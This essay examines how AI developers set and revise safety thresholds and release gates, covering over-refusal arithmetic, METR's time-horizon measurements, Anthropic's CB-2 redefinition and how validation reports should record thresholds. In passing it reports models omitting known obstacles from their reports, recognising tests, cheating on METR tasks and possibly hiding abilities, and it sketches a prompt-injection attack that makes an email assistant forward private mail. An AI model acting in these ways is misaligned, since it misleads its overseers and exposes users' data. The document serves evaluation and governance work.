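To judge the decision properly, outsiders would need the model's scores, the thresholds and an estimate of how much harm the failures would have caused. OpenAI usually describes its tests in a system card when it launches a major model, but it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before launch. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the smaller release GPT-6.1 Terra, has separate sections on whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. Equivalent results for GPT-6.1 Astra would show how far it had regressed.

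False passes are also easier to discover than false blocks. Millions of people used the GPT-4o update, and its faults soon became obvious. The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can observe whether it would have caused harm. A developer that learns only from visible failures will therefore tend to make its gates stricter, even if many of its past blocks were unnecessary.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it. Outsiders can't tell which without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same test. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising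 when it was being tested, so its good results may be a weaker guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Refusing legitimate requests

Blocking a whole model is rare and visible, but a released model can also be too cautious, refusing harmless requests thousands of times a day. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. It will block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one, so it is worthwhile only if answering a malicious request does at least 100 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. That is easy to believe for help with a pandemic virus, but not for questions about picking locks.

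False blocks affect people such as nurses asking about overdoses and security staff testing their own networks. Many will rephrase the question or switch to another product without complaining, so the developer may never learn how often its filter was wrong. The developer can measure false blocks alongside false passes by including a set of legitimate but sensitive requests that the model must answer.

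Developers can sometimes reduce both errors at once. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. But moving the boundary of what a model will refuse usually trades one error for the other. OpenAI adjusted this boundary for high-risk requests in GPT-6.2 Astra after finding that the model had become easier to jailbreak. If the change made the model stricter, it probably also led the model to refuse some legitimate users.

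### Thirteen checks, two of them informative

A gate can also block good versions because its checks have little to do with quality. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined 13 automatic checks on an AI agent that builds interactive programs from written requests, to find which checks were good enough to block a program automatically. Xu counted a program as broken if an AI judge rejected it or a user reported that it didn't work, and as acceptable if it passed the judge, was published and drew no complaint.

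For each check, Xu calculated the share of broken programs that it flagged minus the share of acceptable programs that it flagged. A check that flags programs at random scores zero. These are some of the results:

| Check | Broken programs flagged | Acceptable programs flagged | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any script error | 63 of 235 | 15 of 315 | 22.0 |
| Only script errors that the program fails to handle | 39 of 235 | 1 of 315 | 16.3 |
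| Engine metadata | 57 of 175 | 28 of 175 | 16.6 |
| Editable schema | 174 of 175 | 175 of 175 | −0.6 |
| Blank screen, each of two versions | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 | 0 |

Only the checks for script errors and engine metadata clearly separated broken programs from acceptable ones after Xu corrected for the number of checks. There was weak evidence that two others did, and the remaining nine had effects indistinguishable from zero. Three of those nine flagged almost every program, so requiring programs to pass any one of them would have blocked nearly all releases. Another three of the nine never flagged anything.

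Even the best check produces more false alarms than true ones when few programs are broken. If 10% of programs are broken, a script error raises the probability that a program is broken to 38%, and the absence of one lowers it only to 7.9%. Under the cost rule, this check changes the right decision only if a false pass costs between about 1.6 and 12 times as much as a false block. Above that range, the team should hold the program whatever the check finds, and below it, the team should release the program whatever the check finds.

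Xu's measure treats missed faults and false alarms as equally important, which can favour the wrong check. The check limited to unhandled errors scores lower on this measure, but about 85% of its alarms would be correct if 10% of programs were broken. The broader check adds more alarms, but only about one in five of these are correct. Blocking on the extra alarms makes sense only if a false pass is at least about four times as harmful as a false block.

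Changing a threshold can't fix a check that measures the wrong thing. The detector built to find blank screens caught none of the 90 programs that people had labelled as showing one. It checks whether a few points on the screen are nearly the same colour. Xu also tried average brightness, but the best threshold caught 84% of the blank screens and also flagged 66% of the acceptable ones.

The system also skipped several checks when a program seemed unsafe to run, and it recorded each skipped check as a pass. This happened with about one in six broken programs and almost no acceptable ones. As a result, no check that required running the program could catch more than about 84% of the broken programs, however well it was designed.

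These results come from one system over a short period, and Xu chose the samples for convenience. The labels depend partly on the AI judge, and some users had less time than others to complain. Xu measured each check separately, so a check that looks useless overall might still catch a rare fault that all the others miss. "Broken" here means that a program didn't work, not that it was dangerous. The study gives good reason to test each check before it can block a release, but its figures don't show how common useless checks are elsewhere.

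### Gates that staff learn to override

Most gates allow someone to release a version despite a block, which is sensible because an engineer may find that the alarm came from a faulty test. But engineers tend to ignore a check whose alarms are mostly false, like the one for script errors. That check catches 27% of broken programs. If engineers approved half of the blocked programs without looking, it would stop only 13%.

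A stricter gate can let more unsafe versions through if engineers override it more often. Suppose a strict gate catches 90% of unsafe versions, but engineers override 40% of its blocks. It then stops 54% of unsafe versions. A more lenient gate that catches 70% stops 63% if engineers override only 10% of its blocks.

Engineers are more likely to dismiss an alarm that comes without an explanation. In Xu's study, 32.5% of the AI judge's rejections listed no fault, which left nothing for a person to check. Deadlines add pressure to override the gate, especially when the person who can override it is also responsible for releasing on time. When the potential harm is irreversible, someone else should have to approve the override.

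A team can use its past overrides to check whether the gate is too strict. If it released 100 blocked versions and later found three unsafe, about 3% of the overrides were mistakes, or more if some harm went unnoticed. If a false pass is 99 times as harmful as a false block, the limit on mistaken overrides is 1%, so the team is overriding the gate too readily. If a false pass is only nine times as harmful, the limit is 10%, and the gate is probably blocking too many good versions.

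## Thresholds that had to be set again: METR's time horizons and Anthropic's CB-2

A threshold can also shift without an override, and less obviously, when evaluators change the test behind the score or a developer rewrites the standard that the score represents. In 2026 the research organisation METR changed how it measures the abilities of AI agents, and Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

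### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves. Developers give it access to their models but don't pay it for the work. Its best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

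The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks and estimates the times for the rest. The agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. On this curve, the odds of success at a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly these odds fall as tasks get longer.

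For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Those two figures give a β of about 0.83, and the resulting curve gives GPT-5 a 14% chance of completing a 20-hour task, so an agent can sometimes complete tasks much longer than its 50% horizon. In a note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main creators corrected the common misreading of the horizon as the time an agent can work alone, and warned that many readers overstate the precision of the estimates.

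### Twenty hours as a safe level

METR used GPT-5's result to judge whether slightly better models might soon become dangerous, and concluded that this was unlikely. In November 2025, METR repeated the assessment for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR considered the risk that AI might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and the risk that an agent might acquire and defend the resources it needs to run outside human control.

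METR simulated many versions of the past trend and took a value near the top of the range, which gave a projected horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. Most other ways of extending the trend gave horizons below 20 hours. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for a model to pose either danger.

An agent with that horizon would still fail half the time at 20-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about five hours. To make researchers ten times faster, AI would have to automate nearly all the engineering, because checking and correcting an agent's code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Agents also do worse in messy real settings than on tests. For example, some could solve hour-long programming problems but still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

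In effect, 20 hours was a rule-out threshold based on expert judgement. METR had no data linking a horizon to a probability of catastrophe. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, for example that OpenAI hadn't trained the model to hide its abilities.

### New tasks, new scores

In January, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again:

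| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Although the models hadn't changed, GPT-5 would have been under a three-hour limit on the old tasks and over it on the new ones. No single factor converts old horizons into new ones, so a 20-hour limit on the old tasks has no exact equivalent on the new ones. METR noted that most new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but these were wide (GPT-5's ran from 68 to 281 minutes). METR considered the new task set enough of an improvement to justify a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

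The trend also changed. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. At those rates, the time to get from GPT-5's horizon to 20 hours falls from about 17 months to 11. A developer that had planned to finish its safeguards before models reached 20 hours would have six months less to prepare, even though no model had improved.

METR could not remeasure all 33 models that had time horizons on the old tasks, because companies had withdrawn some of the models and others would have needed special software. It kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A developer that defines a threshold relative to an old model can face the same problem, because it can't derive the number again once the model is unavailable.

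### A corrected formula

In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve fitting. The formula had included a penalty on steepness, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so few results show where their success rate falls to 50%. A curve that is too shallow puts that point at too long a task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

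METR also examined choices that weren't mistakes, using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon:

| Method | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
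| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors in length | 5 hours 20 minutes |

If Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every short task, its estimated horizon would be a quarter shorter, because its few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve. Without them, the curve falls more steeply and reaches 50% sooner. Excluding public tasks also shortens the horizon, almost entirely because it removes a handful of research-engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those problems, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

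The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. It calculates that four in five of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that the longest estimates are probably too high. METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60% in the leading models' horizons.

METR points out that reasonable methods generally give results within the existing confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Horizons with this much uncertainty are useful for tracking progress over several years, when they grow many times over, but are little help in deciding whether Opus 4.6 is above or below a ten-hour limit.

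### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or 270

METR (2026) already called the new set of tasks nearly saturated in a progress report on its work up to February. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June, when METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that rule, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, but it was more than 270 hours if those attempts counted as successes.

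Discarding them gave 71 hours but also removed data from several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The trade magazine R&D World reports a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

The scoring rule had mattered much less before. In the November test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found real cheating in 14 of 385 attempts. Counting those attempts as successes would have raised the horizon only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, whereas the same change multiplied Sol's estimate by 24.

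None of the three rules is neutral. Counting a shortcut as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without it. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. When the aim is to rule out a danger, counting shortcuts as successes is again the more cautious choice, so the 11.3-hour figure isn't enough on its own.

### A limit beyond the range of the test

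Suppose a developer had adopted METR's 20 hours as a fixed limit. On the new tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. With that much uncertainty, a model's estimated horizon has to be below about 8.7 hours to rule out a true horizon of 20 hours. Opus 4.6's estimate was 12 hours in February 2026, three months after METR had described 20 hours as safe, so the developer could not have ruled out that the model had reached the limit.

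The 20-hour limit may have been beyond what METR's old tasks could measure from the start. METR estimated the longest horizon they could measure by constructing a hypothetical composite agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The composite's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that seemed faulty. METR could therefore show that the test worked up to roughly that level, but could not show that it worked up to 20 hours.

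Once models approach the top of the test's range, it can't distinguish a time horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. A rule that stops only models shown to be above 20 hours will then let every model through, while a rule that stops any model that might be above 20 hours will block every leading model until someone builds a better test. The developer needs to choose between these rules before the measurement fails, because afterwards it will know which one allows its model to be released.

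A developer can keep the test useful for longer by setting an earlier trigger, say at eight hours, that requires more evidence. It can also commission harder tasks, but this is slow because someone has to spend days on each task to establish how long it takes. METR has since put more weight on other evidence. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers share evidence on their models' misbehaviour inside the company, on whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and on how much automation is speeding up AI research. This evidence bears more directly on the dangers METR worries about than a time horizon does, but most of the data is available only to the developer.

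### What Anthropic changed in CB-2

Unlike METR, which changed its measurement, Anthropic changed a definition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB-1* concerns known weapons. Like the earlier ASL-3 threshold, it concerns significant help to people with a basic scientific education. *CB-2* concerns novel weapons, which take much rarer expertise to develop.

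Anthropic's previous threshold for state programmes, the higher one, dates from March 2025. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and changed CB-2 in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. The previous definition focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms.

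Under the new definition, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team could then use the model to design, test, prepare and spread a new agent without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need. According to footnotes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), there might be a few hundred such specialists in the world, the team might have millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top programmes, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

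### Clarification or revision?

Anthropic announced that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to follow the threat more closely. The company called the change a clarification of what it had always meant in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as ConductAtlas quotes it.

That description is defensible. Almost any good model assists an expert in some way, if only by finding papers faster, so "assisting" needs a limit. The new wording specifies the obstacle that matters, and evaluators can ask specialists whether the model overcomes it.

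But a model can assist people without replacing them. Suppose a team with doctorates and an experienced weapons scientist can design a new agent in one year with a model instead of two. The model has helped the team a great deal, but it hasn't replaced the scientist, so it could meet the old definition and not the new one. The new definition is harder to meet when a team already has a leading specialist, though it could be easier to meet in one respect, since it also covers teams without one.

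Anthropic argued that its past reasons for judging a model below CB-2 would still hold under the new definition. This is weak evidence that the meaning stayed the same, because a model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one. A better test would be whether a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, yet it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. That description comes close to CB-2's old wording. Anthropic could reply that the help concerned known weapons, or only some of the steps towards a new one. Without an assessment under both definitions, outsiders can't tell whether the change affected the result.

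### Why an end-state threshold leans towards "not crossed"

To show that a model has crossed CB-2, evaluators need evidence that it could help a team through every stage of the work, whereas a single stage where it falls short is enough to show that it hasn't. They can't run a full trial, because that would mean building and releasing a new weapon. They rely instead on written questions, partial tasks and trials with people, so they can always call the results worrying but incomplete.

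Suppose a model can help with all four stages that Anthropic lists, and a separate test for each stage has an 80% chance of detecting that ability. If the tests are independent, all four will be positive only 41% of the time. Evaluators who require four positive results would therefore judge this dangerous model to be below the threshold 59% of the time, even when acting in good faith.

Warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 would reduce this bias. Each would cover one bottleneck and be based on something a developer can measure, such as how long a team takes to design an agent with the model, or how often an expert has to correct its advice. The developer would decide in advance what each result requires. Halving the design time might trigger more testing by specialists, and advice that rarely needs correction might trigger broader filters. Partial evidence would then count towards stronger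 protection, and anyone who wanted to do less would have to explain why.

Warning levels also have drawbacks. Help at one stage may add little danger if another stage still stops the attacker, and filters on biology questions hinder legitimate researchers. A level could also become obsolete as quickly as the expert average on the virology test did. These are good reasons to keep the early responses modest, but they don't justify a developer waiting for evidence about the whole process before committing to anything.

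Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning for automated AI research. In its policy, it suggests adding "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds that would trigger milder measures, but it suggests nothing similar for CB-2. In February 2026 it admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an older threshold for automated research had become difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had already committed to reporting on the danger of sabotage by every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model crossed the threshold.

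### The unwritten level in between

In practice, Anthropic already treats some models below CB-2 as more dangerous than others. It found Claude Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2, but released it in September 2026 with safeguards that also restrict biology research abilities with both good and harmful uses. It released Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with the narrower safeguards it had used for Opus 5.

Anthropic explains the difference by saying that both smaller models are well below Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons. It gives no score that separates the two groups, and its comparisons are not entirely consistent. It places Haiku 5.5 "below" Opus 5 but "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5. Elsewhere it describes Sonnet 5.5 as similar to Opus 5 or weaker. If Anthropic stated a warning level, readers could at least see which result determines the safeguards.

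For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests in this area. It reasoned that Haiku 5.5 is weaker than Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and that none of these meets CB-2, so Haiku 5.5 can't meet it either. This is a sensible way to save effort, but any mistake about the stronger models carries over to Haiku 5.5. The ranking also doesn't hold for every task. Haiku 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to design new ones.

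Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably doesn't meet CB-2, but they were concerned about how much the finding depended on a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three had found the model inadequate, up to 63% of similar experts could still disagree under the zero-failure rule.

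The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. Mythos 5.1 had a budget of one million tokens to design RNA sequences, and the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources. They recommended giving the model more computing power or showing how its score changes with the budget. Their strongest criticism was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had arranged outside reviews of other dangers.

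### From thresholds to overall risk

When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it stopped using tests specified in advance, because they could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary, and because its most accurate tests changed often. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, taking into account the model's abilities, its safeguards and the people who might misuse it.

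Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, say whether models have crossed the relevant thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. These reports suit cases like CB-2, where a model just below the threshold may be nearly as dangerous as one just above it. They can also cover dangers that come from a weak safeguard rather than a stronger model.

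An overall judgement is harder to check than a threshold, however, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good assessment. Independent review could partly make up for this. The policy guarantees a full external review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing CB-2 doesn't guarantee one, although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, can request a review at any time.

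Crossing CB-2 would also change less than readers might expect from the name. For its own part, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, which resembles what it has done for Opus 5.5, and to advise policymakers on early detection. It includes much stronger security against model theft only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. These limited consequences weaken the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the definition to avoid expensive safeguards. They also mean that the threshold now serves more to inform the public than to control a release, so its meaning needs to stay clear.

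### What each organisation told its readers

METR published the old and new horizons side by side, along with its data and code. When it corrected the formula, it explained which models' horizons the error had inflated and by roughly how much. Anyone who had based a threshold on the old values could work out whether a model now fell on the other side of it. METR also had no product whose release depended on the result.

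Anthropic also disclosed its change, giving a reason and publishing a marked-up version of the policy. But it was changing its own threshold while its models were approaching it, and it gave no list of earlier models judged under both definitions. New knowledge about a threat can justify a new definition at such a time, but the developer then has more reason to show what difference the change makes.

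Anthropic did this better in July, when version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research. The new version excludes cases where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but other factors slow it enough that the overall pace stays the same or falls. Because the exclusion is explicit, critics can argue that it is too broad. For CB-2, Anthropic could say whether a model that halves an expert team's work without replacing its specialist would count, and publish its judgement of Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 under both definitions.

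## What a validation report should state, and what should reopen a threshold

A developer can make any gate as easy to check as METR's revised horizons by adding a *threshold entry* to the validation report. The entry is a short record of what the number means, where it came from, who may change it and when it expires.

The closest published standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers how to report tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Twenty-three experts from government, companies, universities and civil society advised on it. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. For full credit on thresholds, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, justify those ranges, and disclose whether it chose them before running the test. It must also describe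 the evidence that would have changed its conclusion.

Developers were not doing this in spring 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of the time. All three reports failed the same seven of the 23 criteria compared. None contained a sample question, a full account of how the testers got the model to perform at its best, or concrete results that would have overturned its conclusion. All three scorers had helped to write the standard, and they acknowledge that scoring takes judgement. The reports also came out before the standard did, so later ones may do better.

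STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test. A threshold entry also needs to state the consequences of errors, the person responsible for the threshold, and its expiry date, none of which are on STREAM's checklist.

### The number, its ground and its date

An entry begins with the value, its unit and whether it is a minimum or a maximum. This direction is easy to get wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own software for testing safety benchmarks and found that, on a test of social stereotypes, it had marked the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer. One model had scored 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness, by preferring the stereotype almost every time. A gate that required "at least 0.95" would have passed the model because of its bias. If the entry had defined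 the score as "the share of pairs in which the model prefers the less stereotyped sentence", a reviewer could have checked whether the software measured that.

A threshold can be meaningless if it counts the wrong unit. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build software that sorts patients by urgency from messages in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's most widely spoken language. The specification required a million examples, and a program produced them in 130 seconds by recombining a small stock of phrases. The specification also required 3,000 distinct phrases written by people, but the project had only 165. The evaluation set had 17,942 rows built from just nine sentences. A safety team makes the same mistake if it counts 10,000 rewordings of 25 dangerous questions as 10,000 tests.

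Next come the ground and its source. Bayizere labels each condition in the project's acceptance gate according to how well he can justify it:

| Condition | Ground |
|---|---|
| The model catches at least 95% of critical cases | Inherited, with no source that Bayizere could verify |
| The average F1 score over three levels of urgency exceeds 2/3 | Derived |
| Critical alarms are right more often, by a set margin, than if the model merged critical and urgent cases | A clinical judgement that nobody has made |

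An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A model that ignores one of the three urgency levels scores 0 on that level, so its average can't exceed 2/3, even if it is perfect on the other two. The derived threshold is still weak, because a model with an average of 0.70 could score as little as 0.10 on its worst level. But critics can see what it guarantees, which they can't do for the 95%. The project's requirements document gives a different figure, 91%, for the same quantity. A company should therefore keep each threshold in one entry and have its other documents refer to that entry.

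"Default" is an acceptable reason for a threshold if the developer admits that the value is a default and plans to replace it. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that checks the actions of AI assistants in hospitals, such as sending a referral, before they take effect. The paper describes values such as a confidence cut-off of 0.9 as conservative starting points for each hospital to adjust to the task and its risk.

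A validation report should state when the threshold was set, because a threshold chosen after the results will usually fit them. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that checks a model's activations for signs that its safety training has been removed. Messenger set the pass mark at 3.5, between a tampered model that scored 3.3 and a group of intact models whose lowest score was 3.8. Two other tampered models in his full set of 14 scored 4.54 and 5.45, so they passed, and the one that scored 5.45 complied with nearly all the harmful requests in a separate test. Messenger also left out each model in turn, set the thresholds using the other 13, and then used them to classify the model he had left out. This classified only ten of the 14 correctly.

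A developer can avoid this by *pre-registering* the threshold, which means publishing it or giving a copy to a credible outsider before the test. For full credit, STREAM requires a report to state whether the developer did so. It also calls for the report to state how long the safety team had to study the results before release, since a team with two days will find it hard to question a convenient interpretation.

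### The test behind the number

A threshold applies to one version of one test. For o3, OpenAI used a form of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single right answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When the test's designers had the models pick every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A gate based on whether the new model outscored the old one would have given opposite results on the two forms. The experts' average of 22.1%, which Anthropic used as its threshold, comes from the harder form, so it isn't comparable with a score of 59% on the easier one.

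The entry should state the number of independent test items and whether the measured score or the end of its confidence interval must meet the threshold. It should also state the performance that the developer assumed when choosing the sample size, because an optimistic assumption can make a small sample look sufficient. Bayizere calculated how many critical cases he would need for an 80% chance of showing that a model catches at least 91% of them. He would need 145 cases if the model's true rate is 97%, 365 if it is 95%, and 1,535 if it is 93%.

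Graders need version numbers as well, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Li and colleagues corrected one error in their software and created another in a test of toxic language. The software compared how likely the model was to answer with each of two words, but it checked only the model's 50 most likely words, which usually included neither. In those cases it used a default answer, and the scores still looked plausible. They noticed the error only when they read the raw outputs. They recommend that every repair come with an automatic test that fails on the old code.

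The entry should state the computing budget because a model may do better with more time or more attempts. STREAM gives full credit only if a report states the limits on time or tokens and the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. For a gate against misuse, the developer must also state how many attempts the attacker gets, what the attacker knows and whether the attacker can learn from failed attempts.

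### The cost of errors and the margin

KinyaMed's first gate required only that the model catch enough of the critical cases. One version passed by catching 97% of them, but it also labelled almost all the urgent cases critical and recognised fewer than 1% as urgent. In a full waiting room, staff would be unable to tell who should go first. Because the gate had no condition on false alarms, nobody had to decide how much harm false alarms did. An entry with separate lines for a false pass and a false block forces the team to make that decision.

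The *margin* is the distance between the result and the threshold. The developer should also report whether a plausible change in the threshold would change the decision. It can check this with a *threshold sweep*, which means applying the gate again at several threshold values.

In their audit, Li and colleagues edited benchmark questions to change either the meaning or only the wording, then divided the effect of the meaning edits on a model's score by the effect of the wording edits. This ratio becomes very large when rewording has almost no effect, so they calculated it only if rewording changed the score by at least 0.02. They admit that 0.02 was an engineering choice, and note that with 200 questions, two standard errors are about 0.07 for a rate near 50%. That comparison may be too harsh on the 0.02 minimum, because two standard errors are only about 0.02 for a rate near 2%. A report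 should therefore state which quantity its standard error describes.

In their sweep, cut-offs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 put all ten results in the same categories. A cut-off of 0.1 would have reclassified the two results that had passed every check they had implemented, but they tried nothing between 0.05 and 0.1, a range that includes 0.07. A sweep is more useful when it continues until the decision changes and the report states that value, because readers can then judge whether the threshold could plausibly be that far off.

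A validation report should also state how noisy the result is. Messenger's scanner gives a warning for scores between 2.0 and 3.5 and a pass above that. The typical 95% interval for a model's score is 3.4 wide, more than twice the width of the warning band, and for many models it includes the pass mark. Messenger reports this and advises readers to rely on the lower end of the interval.

### Who may change the number

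Li and colleagues concede that their checklist assigns no owner to its thresholds and has no rules against gaming them. Without an owner, even a well-kept record may have no effect. Bayizere counts 13 occasions on which his project had correctly recorded a fact that nobody read. In the worst one, the project had noted in a file from the start that every row in one evaluation set used phrases that were also in the training data.

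Software can check part of a validation report. Wu and colleagues divide their rules into fixed and adjustable ones. Under the fixed rules, every action that changes something must pass the checks, unresolved uncertainty can never lead to approval, the system records every decision, and each process has a named owner. Hospitals may adjust numerical cut-offs, but only within declared ranges. Their software rejects any configuration that omits a fixed rule or puts a number outside its range. A release gate could use the same method to refuse to run when its threshold entry has no owner or has expired.

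ClinGuard also has a procedure for changing a threshold. If staff override a check too often, the hospital tries a new threshold in *shadow mode*, where it runs on real cases without affecting them, and adopts it only after clinicians have reviewed the results. The hospital also tracks near misses, because impatient staff could otherwise weaken the threshold by overriding the check. Wu and colleagues have built a demonstration on past hospital records but have not used the system in live care, so the design is sensible, but there is no evidence yet that it works.

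An expiry date catches slow changes that no single event reveals. The Santander protocol for automating jobs projects each risk score forward and requires a new assessment when the projection crosses the limit. In one example, a job scores 0.62 for regulatory exposure against a limit of 0.70, with an assumed rise of 0.05 a year. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues schedule the new assessment after three years, when the projected score is 0.77, but the projection crosses 0.70 after about 19 months. The delay arises because the protocol checks the projection only at one, three and five years. An expiry date should fall before the earliest plausible crossing.

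### A complete entry

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads and answers customers' email. Attackers may use prompt injection to make the assistant forward private mail to them. The company wants an attacker who makes 100 attempts to have less than a 5% chance of succeeding at all. All the figures in this entry are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value, unit and direction | An attacker can break fewer than 5% of email tasks within 100 attempts each; lower is better |
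| Ground | Exploitability: 20 campaigns a year × 5% × $50,000 per successful campaign = $50,000, the highest expected yearly loss the company accepts |
| Sources | Campaigns: 14 in last year's incident log, plus an allowance for growth. Cost: estimate by security and legal staff. Accepted loss: decision of the risk committee |
| Date set | 3 March, one week before testing; an outside auditor holds a copy |
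| Sample and interval rule | 93 tasks drawn at random from typical uses; the upper 95% bound must be below 5%, which allows one broken task |
| Test set-up | Release version with its normal tools and safeguards; a fresh mailbox for each attempt |
| Grader | A program checks whether private mail reached the attacker's address |
| Compute budget | 50,000 tokens per attempt for the assistant and 200,000 for the attacker |
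| Attacker budget | 100 attempts per task by an automated attacker that sees the assistant's replies; monitoring stopped the largest known campaign after 60 emails |
| Cost of a false pass | $150,000 a year above the accepted loss if the true share is 20% |
| Cost of a false block | $30,000 for a two-week delay |
| Result and margin | No task broken; upper bound 3.2%. The pass holds for up to 31 campaigns a year |
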